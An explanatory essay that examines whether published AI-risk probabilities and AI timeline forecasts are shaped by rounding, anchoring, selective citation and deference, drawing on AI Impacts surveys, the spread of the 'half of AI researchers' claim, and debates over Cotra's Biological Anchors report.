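Some AI researchers object that the surveys' questions steer respondents towards certain answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people worried about existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume the existence of machines that may never be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations, which have also backed campaigns about AI's existential risks.

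Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should include the question. She also denies that the questionnaire is mainly about extinction. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

The other complaint is about who takes part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who ignored her invitation, guessed that senior people would be too busy to respond. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. But 59% of those who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance,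 almost the same as the 58% of all respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

AI Impacts tried to hide the survey's topic, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". In 2023, about 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit in protest at the questions about extinction. The median is also still 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. This is good evidence against the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but the results still lack answers from sceptics who refused to take part, such as Dietterich.

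It is uncertain how many sceptics refused to take part. An informal poll suggested to Grace that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks this is too high. If the figure is right and all of those people would have answered below 5%, the share of researchers below 5% would rise from 42% to 47%, and the median would still be 5%. This assumes that the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part. Changing the median would require a good many more sceptics among the non-respondents. A response bias that was the same every year could also make the median too high or too low without anyone copying earlier estimates.

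### A panel that answers again

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel repeatedly, so its data can show whether individuals changed their minds, which the surveys can't do because they use a new sample each time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are level 7 ("technology of the decade") and electricity is level 8 ("technology of the century"). It matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times.

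Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, and that level replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice among superforecasters. The institute had already published the first round's results, in which the median expert chose "technology of the century". Panellists may have moved towards that level because of the published result, but nine months of rapid AI progress would also push people up from level 7. About 74% of panellists stayed within one level of their first answer, though one level is a wide margin when the average answers are so close together.

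Some of the panel's questions give panellists a reason to consider each other's views. For the question on artificial general intelligence, they estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. A panellist who expects the others to be hard to convince should give a later date than her own judgement of the technology suggests. This kind of question is easy to misread. According to comments on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report because it had misdescribed a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

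Even experienced forecasters seem to round. In the institute's survey on major risks from AI, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. The medians were 1% and 5% by 2050, and 2% and 10% by 2100. Five of these six medians are 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. The institute concludes that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. But a forecaster who thought the chances were 3% and 8% might round them to 2% and 10%, turning a less than threefold increase into a fivefold one.

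Other evidence suggests that AI researchers divide into groups with different reading habits. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 experts and got 111 responses. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an agent that may escape control. The least concerned respondents knew the safety literature least. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. But there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

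Researchers' attitudes to slowing AI may also be changing. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and researchers can change their views on policy without changing their p(doom).

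### Thirty-nine public estimates

Famous people's estimates reach more readers than survey medians do, so they may be the more important anchors. One public list maintained by volunteers included 39 people in autumn 2026. Sixteen gave a single figure, fourteen gave a range, and nine gave only a limit such as "more than 80%". The table shows how often five familiar numbers appear.

| Number | People who gave it as a single figure | People who gave it as a limit or the end of a range |
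|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 2 | 9 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 |

Half of the sixteen single figures are among these five numbers, and 21 of the 39 people used at least one of them. All the single figures are multiples of five except the 12% from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. This is good evidence of rounding but poor evidence of anchoring. If five people had published 37% after someone famous did, we would suspect copying, but five people who publish 10% may share only a preference for round numbers.

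The people who compile such lists also round the estimates, which can make them look more alike than they were. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Buterin's estimate as 10%. It gives 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, while the longer list gives 50%.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy put the risk below 0.01% and at 99.9% or more, respectively. Estimates this far apart would not occur if the whole field were strongly anchored on one number. Suppose everyone gave a published estimate of 10% a weight of 0.4, which is typical of laboratory experiments. Someone who privately thought the risk was zero would then publish 4%, and someone who was certain of doom would publish 64%. Fourteen of the 39 people are entirely outside those limits. LeCun and Yampolskiy can each have given the 10% a weight of at most about a thousandth.

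This calculation assumes that people average percentages. If they average orders of magnitude instead, as someone used to thinking about tiny probabilities might, LeCun could have started from a private estimate of about one in a million and still published 0.01%. But private opinions would then be even further apart than public ones, so the field would still be far from agreement.

If different groups anchor on different numbers, the range of published estimates could stay almost the same. Suppose six people privately think the risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 95%, and each publishes a weighted average, with a weight of 0.6 on their private estimate and 0.4 on an anchor. The first three mostly read sceptics and anchor on 1%, while the others mostly read worried people and anchor on 90%. They publish about 1%, 3%, 12%, 60%, 78% and 93%. The range is almost as wide as before, but the gap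 between the two groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 48.

The list of 39 has a gap of this kind between 20% and 50%, where nobody gives a single figure. With only sixteen single figures, this may be chance. People also use 50% to mean that they have no idea, and journalists are more likely to ask someone with a striking opinion. The chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* suggests another reason for groups to form. It sorts people by whether they think outside controls on AI can be sufficient, and people who agree on that should reach similar estimates even if they have never read one another's. The chart comes with a warning that their definitions and time horizons differ.

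## Who repeats and relies on whose figures

Citations can sometimes show where a respondent's number came from, which survey medians can't. Greenberg (2009), a neurologist, traced one medical claim through the papers that repeated it in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* to find out what the claim was based on. Many specialists accepted that beta-amyloid, a protein known for harming the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in muscle fibres and damages them in people with inclusion body myositis.

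He collected the 242 English-language papers in a large medical database that discussed the claim, and recorded which papers each one cited for it. He then marked the papers that contained relevant experimental data and labelled each of the 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical. Four of the papers with data, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six others weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, 28 of the 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this group of ten, even though nobody had refuted the other six.

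Review articles did much to spread the claim. Suppose one review cites an experiment and ten later papers cite the review. This creates 21 chains of citation (one from the review to the experiment, ten from the later papers to the review, and ten from the later papers through the review to the experiment), but there is still only one experiment. In Greenberg's network, 63% of about 220,000 such chains ran through a single review.

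Some authors also altered the meaning of papers they cited, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. For example, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients. In citation transmutation, a hypothesis becomes a fact just by being cited. One paper had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating that the deposits come before other damage. A dead-end citation leads to a paper that doesn't address the claim.

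Greenberg did no experiments to test the claim. He suggests that the belief may be an information cascade, but adds that many authors may never have heard of the critical papers. Citations don't show whether an author suppressed her doubts or had none. Other researchers have since found a similar pattern in cancer surgery. According to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a network of 72 studies of removing tumours that have spread to the lungs contained only two citations to an article questioning whether the operation works. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* reports that researchers who mapped published figures for suicide among physicians could not identify any single primary source.

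### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 many people repeated the claim that half of all AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. The claim comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which put three questions about very bad outcomes to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
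|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 162 | 10% | About half |

The claim comes from the question about control, which had the highest median. Grace (2022) explained the day after the results came out that she had added the two narrower questions because "extremely bad" seemed ambiguous in retrospect. Her post was also one of the first to shorten the wording, describing both new questions as being about human extinction although both also covered disempowerment. A reader complained that she had used "x-risk" and "extinction" for the same outcome, and said he had at first thought this explained why the medians differed.

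The claim reached a much larger audience through a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that had presented it to heads of institutions and media organisations in three American cities. The group's podcast page for *The AI Dilemma* (2023) says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". This keeps the 10% and the reference to control, but omits disempowerment and describes half of the respondents as half of AI researchers.

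In the talk, as transcribed by The Singju Post, the speakers asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane that half of its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing. This comparison makes the survey answers seem much better founded than they were, because aircraft engineers know the plane they have built, while the researchers were guessing about future systems.

Harris and Raskin made a more cautious claim in a television interview with Lester Holt. The transcript in *Video Link* refers to a survey of AI researchers in which "nearly half" gave at least a 10% chance. That fits the 48% from the question about extremely bad outcomes better than the result from the question about control. The two results were close enough that people could switch between the questions unnoticed.

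In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark dropped the reference to control when he wrote, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If he took this from the talk, he combined the answer to one question with the wording of another, whose median was 5%. This would be a mild case of citation diversion, though he may also have rounded up the 48%. He linked to the survey, so readers could check. He compared the result to half of all astronomers giving an asteroid a 10% chance of wiping us out, though astronomers would calculate that chance from the asteroid's measured orbit.

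News sites then repeated the claim from the talk and the article. Futurism quoted Tegmark. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quoted Harris and left the 10% out of its headline. Taken literally, that headline understates the survey result, because three-quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 0% and so think AI could cause one. But many readers probably took it to mean that half of researchers expect extinction. On a forum, one writer turned "at least 10%" into a statement about what a "median 10%" of respondents believed, and a reader had to correct them several times.

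The follow-up survey led to a new version of the claim. Scientific American describes headlines from January 2024 to the effect that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. In the survey, half of respondents gave a chance of 5% or more. The headlines treated this median as a shared opinion, although answers ranged from zero to near certainty.

Some later versions are more accurate than earlier ones. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares's book, gives the 48%, attributes it to respondents, and keeps the words "extremely bad". But it describes the respondents as 738 conference attendees. They were people who had written conference papers, and only 559 of them answered that question.

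The plane comparison also appears without the survey. In September 2026, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. By then, the estimates under discussion came from Hubinger and other well-known people. The comparison is obvious, so the journalists may have thought of it themselves.

### The fact-check and the survey team's reply

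Sundin makes the most detailed objection to the claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check from May 2023. He points out that AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers and only 162 answered the question about control, a response rate he gives as 4%. Of the 162, 81 put the risk at 10% or more. He also criticises the historian Yuval Noah Harari for writing in the New York Times that "over 700 top academics" had been asked, when 738 people had answered any part of the survey and many more had been contacted.

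The 4% figure is misleading. AI Impacts explains that it shows most questions to only a random subset of respondents, so that it can ask more questions without lengthening the survey. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The response rate in 2022 was 17%, and the 162 were roughly a random sample of those who took part. With only 162 answers, the margin of error around 50% is about eight percentage points either way, before allowing for any bias in who responded.

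Sundin's count also doesn't quite fit the published median. If 81 of 162 people gave at least 10%, the other 81 gave less, and the median would fall halfway between 10% and the next lower answer. AI Impacts reports a median of exactly 10%, so the true count was probably slightly higher, and one or two people could have changed the median if they had answered differently.

Sundin's objection to the choice of question is stronger. Anyone who wanted a striking number could pick the question about control and ignore the broader one about extinction, which had half the median. They could also ignore the good outcomes. In the survey, 20% of respondents thought an extremely good outcome was at least 50% likely, compared with 9% for an extremely bad one. Sundin says someone could just as well have announced that AI researchers see a 50% chance of paradise. He also rejects the plane comparison, because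 nobody has a blueprint for the plane, and compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers how safe jumbo jets are.

Dropping the word "respondents" may matter more than any other change. A commenter on Grace's post about the 2023 survey noted that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, half of the respondents would represent only a quarter of the researchers. AI Impacts thinks a bias this large is implausible, partly because respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median. That argument is reasonable, but it is about the people who replied, and readers who see only the popular version of the claim can't tell that it is needed.

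The survey team also accepts that dropping "disempowerment" can mislead people. Respondents didn't say how much of their probability was for everyone dying and how much was for outcomes such as a permanent loss of control, and some wrote in other concerns. They also may not have thought carefully about their answers. Dietterich told Scientific American that he didn't think most people who answer such surveys were "performing a careful risk analysis". A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objected to the post's use of the figure to argue that researchers' public behaviour didn't match their beliefs. If the answers were quick guesses, the researchers' behaviour may not contradict what they believe.

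The number has held up better than the wording around it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the larger 2023 survey, found a similar share, between 38% and 51% depending on the question. People repeated a real result but left out the details needed to interpret it, which is quite different from the beta-amyloid case, where authors ignored most of the evidence against the claim.

A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers has since been reported as showing the opposite. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that the survey "suggests not". AI Impacts objects that the survey had a response rate of 4%, which here does mean the share of people who replied.

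### Toby Ord's 1 in 10 and an Oxford questionnaire

This repetition shows that people found the figure useful in arguments, but not that it changed anyone's own p(doom). To show that, we need cases in which someone used an old estimate to make a new one, and there are a few for two older figures.

The earlier one is from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, where participants filled in an informal questionnaire. Their median probability of superintelligent AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Their median for such AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, which suggests that some were rounding or thought that a disaster on that scale would kill everyone. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote up the results, advised readers to treat them with caution.

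In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years at 1 in 10. This includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. He has explained the number as roughly a 50% chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that we then lose control of our future. Someone who uses Ord's 10% as the risk *if* such AI is built is therefore halving his estimate of that risk.

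Ord also said that his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%. Few AI risk estimates come with anything like a stated error range, but people who repeat "1 in 10" usually leave this one out. In the same book, he cited the 5% from AI Impacts' 2016 survey as a sign that leading researchers took the danger seriously. His estimate was twice as high, so he evidently did not just adopt theirs.

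Karger recalled that at least a few XPT experts based their forecasts on Ord's figure. We can't tell how far from 10% their estimates would have been without it. Even if they had good reason to trust his work, their estimates weren't separate evidence that he was right.

The 2008 figure of 5% is harder to connect to later ones. It equals the median in three of AI Impacts' surveys, but there is no sign that the thousands of machine learning researchers surveyed had read a short report on a conference questionnaire, and 5% is a natural round number. The coincidence could still influence someone who reads a list of past estimates. Four of the seven earlier forecasts shown to XPT participants were 5%, and a reader might count these as four confirmations without checking whether they came from separate people or answered the same question.

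Both figures have also been compared with later estimates. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI safety answered a survey about the risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that such systems would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. A researcher who kept a database of such estimates compared this median with about 15 earlier ones, including Ord's and the Oxford conference's, and found that it was roughly the fourth highest. He had expected it to fall near the middle.

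He then looked for reasons why it hadn't, much as a physicist does when a result is far from the accepted value. He considered chance, differences in the questions, and an unusually pessimistic group of respondents. There was good reason to suspect the last. Of the 27 respondents who named their employer, five worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff gave a median of 70%. A similar survey of 75 people had only one respondent from there among the 43 who named an employer, and its median was 10%, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse of AI. His search couldn't bias the survey, because the results were already public. He also said that an equally low result would have surprised him as much. Someone who did the same search before publishing could have changed their answer as a result.

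The discussion of that survey also contains a rare first-hand account of the pressure to conform. One participant recalled feeling odd about giving 65% in a survey to things he expected many respected colleagues to put at only 10%. He gave his real numbers because he believed the survey was anonymous. But he had twice noticed himself unintentionally stating lower probabilities of AI arriving soon than he normally would, in conversations with people he thought high probabilities would put off. This is one person's memory, and it concerns what he said, not what he privately believed. If such understatement is common, published numbers could cluster even when private ones don't.

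### Whom people say they rely on for timelines

In the forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke suggested that everyone's knowledge of timelines might come from the same ten or so people, and invited readers to say whom they relied on. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI risk named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report calculated a timeline from estimates of computing needs. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else.

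Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the funder Open Philanthropy, came next, each coming up roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order somewhat but not the overall pattern.

These results give some support to Clarke's worry, since respondents relied heavily on five people. Those five may not all be independent sources, because Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together as having views that depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Some respondents who named less prominent people may also have relied on Cotra indirectly, if those people had relied on her.

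But the survey can't show how many timelines go back to these people. Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of the forums' users. They ranked the people they deferred to but didn't say how much weight they gave each one. Someone who put Cotra first might have copied her date or moved their own a year closer to it. The line between deferring and thinking for oneself is also vague. Someone who spends half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model could reasonably call the result either Cotra's view or her own. And because forecasters tend to admire people who have their own view, some respondents may have put themselves first without doing much independent work.

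One result suggests that the most quoted figures are not always the most influential. Respondents deferred to AI Impacts' surveys less than Clarke had expected, although the 2022 survey soon became famous for the "half of AI researchers" claim. The comparison is imperfect because that claim was about risk and the deference survey was about timelines. Still, campaigners and journalists might plausibly prefer a figure that represents many experts, while people making forecasts prefer someone who has explained her reasoning in detail.

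Relying on such a person can be a justified way to update. Clarke warns that people may then become too sure of a date that few of them have examined, or that groups of friends may settle on similar dates without good reason. He proposes that people say whom they are deferring to, or admit that they have no independent view.

More recent surveys have mostly collected people's estimates but not their sources. In February 2026, for example, attendees at one gathering gave their risk estimates, timelines and spending priorities, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimates were a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 2033 for the arrival of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. To learn whether these numbers came from a handful of well-known forecasters, the organisers would have had to ask each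 person whose estimate had influenced them most and what they would have said without it.

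## Reports that calculate a date or a risk from chosen inputs

Some forecasters publish long reports that calculate a date or a probability step by step, whereas survey respondents just state one. Readers can check each step, which should make anchoring easier to catch. But a forecaster can change the inputs after seeing the result, so, like Lawrence's experimenter, she may stop looking for mistakes once the result seems about right.

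Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a deliberately silly example. A Victorian scientist reasons that the moon travels through space, so people will too once they can build a ship as big as the moon. In 1858 the largest ship is about 200 metres long, and the record has doubled in 15 years. The scientist thinks the moon is 350,000 metres across, so ships must double in length 10.8 times. He suspects that recent growth was unusually fast, so he rounds the doubling time up to 18 years and predicts space travel in 2052. Without the rounding, which looks like harmless caution, he would have predicted 2020, 32 years earlier. Alexander chose the rounding so that the date would match a famous AI forecast.

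### The Biological Anchors report

That forecast came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation has four main inputs: how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount, how fast computation will get cheaper, and how much someone will spend. Training becomes affordable when its falling cost meets the rising budget.

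Cotra used six methods to estimate the first input. Three start from the brain's computing speed and estimate how much training a neural network of similar power would need. They differ in the "horizon", or how long the AI must act before it can learn whether it did well. The other three use the computation a human brain does while growing up, the size of the human genome, and the computation done by all animal brains during evolution.

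| Method | Weight | Operations needed in 2020 | Time for better algorithms to halve this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

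The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% outside all six methods. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years. She calculated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra's lifetime method shows how a surprising output can change an input. A brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, only slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Taken literally, the method implied that transformative AI should arrive almost at once. Cotra raised the computing requirement by a factor of ten thousand and gave the method only 5% of the weight. The usual reasons were that machine learning needs many more examples than a child does, and that otherwise someone would probably have built such an AI already.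 Both are sensible, and the second is evidence, but neither determines whether the correction should be a factor of a hundred or ten thousand. Nobody had an equally obvious reason to question a method that gave 2050.

### Yudkowsky's charge and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks the report through an imaginary conversation. His main objection is that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for us to learn much about one from the other. He argues by analogy that the brain's power use of about 20 watts is no reason to expect human-level AI once computers can draw 20 watts.

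He also suspects that the answer came before the calculation. According to "Platt's law", a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report estimated about 2050, which fits the rule. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy explains that its model has an input for better algorithms, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the 30 years.

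Yudkowsky returns to this later and says he is indignant partly because 30 years still passes for a reasonable answer. Some readers nonetheless consider it a throwaway jibe, since the objection about computation doesn't depend on it.

His imaginary opponents reply that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. That would count against Platt's law, because the forecast date would have stayed the same instead of moving later each year. But this check relies on inputs chosen in 2020. Someone working in 2000 would have had to choose their own, and might have chosen ones that gave 2030.

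Karnofsky (2021) says in his actual reply, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that his own median was 40 years away and that several people who had used the report had medians of 15 years or less. The report therefore didn't force anyone to an estimate of 30 years. He also argues that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the past few decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Karnofsky thinks this prediction will look impressive if transformative AI arrives around 2060, because most people in 1988 would have dismissed the idea.

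Karnofsky concedes that he and Cotra, he more than she, tend to choose later dates than seem most reasonable from the report alone, because they place a burden of proof on surprising claims. This could be justified updating if other people's scepticism reflects evidence that the model leaves out. But it means that their dates partly reflect their overall judgement, not just the report, so some of their agreement with conventional opinion is deliberate.

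Alexander was uneasy that the estimates agreed so closely. Four of Cotra's six methods gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although her estimates of the computation needed differed by a factor of ten trillion. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was also 2052, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had said about 2061. The Metaculus forecasters could have read Cotra's report, and Cotra could have read the survey, which came before her report.

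### Do people always say 30 years?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions and found that the most common ones put AI 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, as we would expect if both groups were repeating a conventional number.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison with non-experts was wrong because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Five people, including Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public. Armstrong then sorted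 the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Platt's law describes these predictions poorly, because the groups differ more than they would if everyone were repeating the same number. Still, AI Impacts (2015) found a median distance of exactly 30 years in an edited version of the data, so the law fits the middle of the range. Matthew Barnett fitted a trend line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it didn't match the law well. When he dropped all predictions later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the match improved and the median was 25 years.

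The law also implies that the distance stays the same over time. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that predictions from before and after 2000 were about equally far from their target dates. This is weak support, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another. The six made before 1980 were all for less than 30 years ahead. If the median had been 30 years then too, the chance of this would be only 1.6%. But those six people may have been unusual. In a 1970s survey of about ten times as many people, most computer scientists thought human-level AI would take more than 40 years.

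People who volunteer a prediction may expect AI sooner than people who are asked for one. In AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions*, the median individual prediction was in the 2030s, while surveys mostly gave 2040–2050. Public predictions could therefore cluster because of who chooses to make them.

A constant distance would not prove anchoring either. If someone thinks that AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, her median will always be about 30 years away. She could make this forecast without reading anyone else's, though she apparently hasn't changed her yearly estimate in response to the years that passed without AI. The law also no longer holds, since most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the distance has shrunk much faster than one year per year.

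### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) examines why Cotra's date now seems about 20 years too late. It relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared her inputs, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor, with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, but they did not account for companies running each training job for longer. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was 200%, a tripling every year.

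"Effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. With corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on a broad one. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about this adjustment and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

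To estimate roughly how much the adjustment mattered, suppose that effective compute had to grow a trillionfold from its 2020 level at a constant rate.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's inputs | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as Hernandez and Brown measured | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as they really did | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
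| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Of the ten-year error, Cotra's own adjustment accounts for less than four years. About five come from the study itself, because algorithms for the most advanced AI improved much faster than those for image recognition. The rest comes from the other inputs. (This leaves out a further judgement. Cotra limited the total gain from better algorithms, to a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon method, and at the real speed they would have reached that limit in just over six years.)

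About half of the error therefore came from a number that Cotra had little freedom to choose. She knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, and it suggested a similar or slightly slower rate. At least one of her judgements also made the date earlier. The price of computation had recently been halving only every three to four years, but she assumed 2.5 years because she had heard good things about the next generation of chips. Someone aiming for 2050 could have kept the slower rate for prices and not changed the estimate of algorithmic progress.

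On the other hand, Lawrence's account would predict this neglect of an important input. If the model had given 2027, Cotra would presumably have rechecked the input she had examined least. Since it gave 2052, close to the dates from surveys and other forecasters, she had less reason to. One critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, noticed at the time that this part of the forecast relied on a single paper, but mentioned it only as an aside to a different complaint.

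A reader of the 2026 review raised a harder objection to clearing Cotra of bias, which is that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she could have changed another input to keep a respectable date. When she moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she gave several reasons, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster, so she evidently had room to adjust other inputs. She also attributed the change more to thinking and talking with people than to events. But the objection is almost impossible to refute, because it would apply to any input she got right. Dated copies of her spreadsheet might help test it, since they would show which inputs she changed after seeing a result.

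The model can produce very different dates. When Alexander changed the weights and assumed lower spending, lower economic growth, a slower fall in the price of computation and faster improvement in algorithms, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Daniel Kokotajlo, who considered Cotra's framework the best available, argued that she had overestimated how much computation was needed. His median was already about 2030 by November 2020, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Yudkowsky has since asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. One answer is that Kokotajlo and Cotra could identify the input they disagreed about, which people who only exchange dates can't do.

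### Did Open Philanthropy have a house view?

If a large funder is known to favour certain numbers, researchers who want its money have a reason to stay close to them. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked people to disprove his belief that Open Philanthropy's views had controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of better ones until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report and another by Joe Carlsmith represented those views, which he summarised as a median of at least 30 years and a risk of "utter AI ruin" below 10%.

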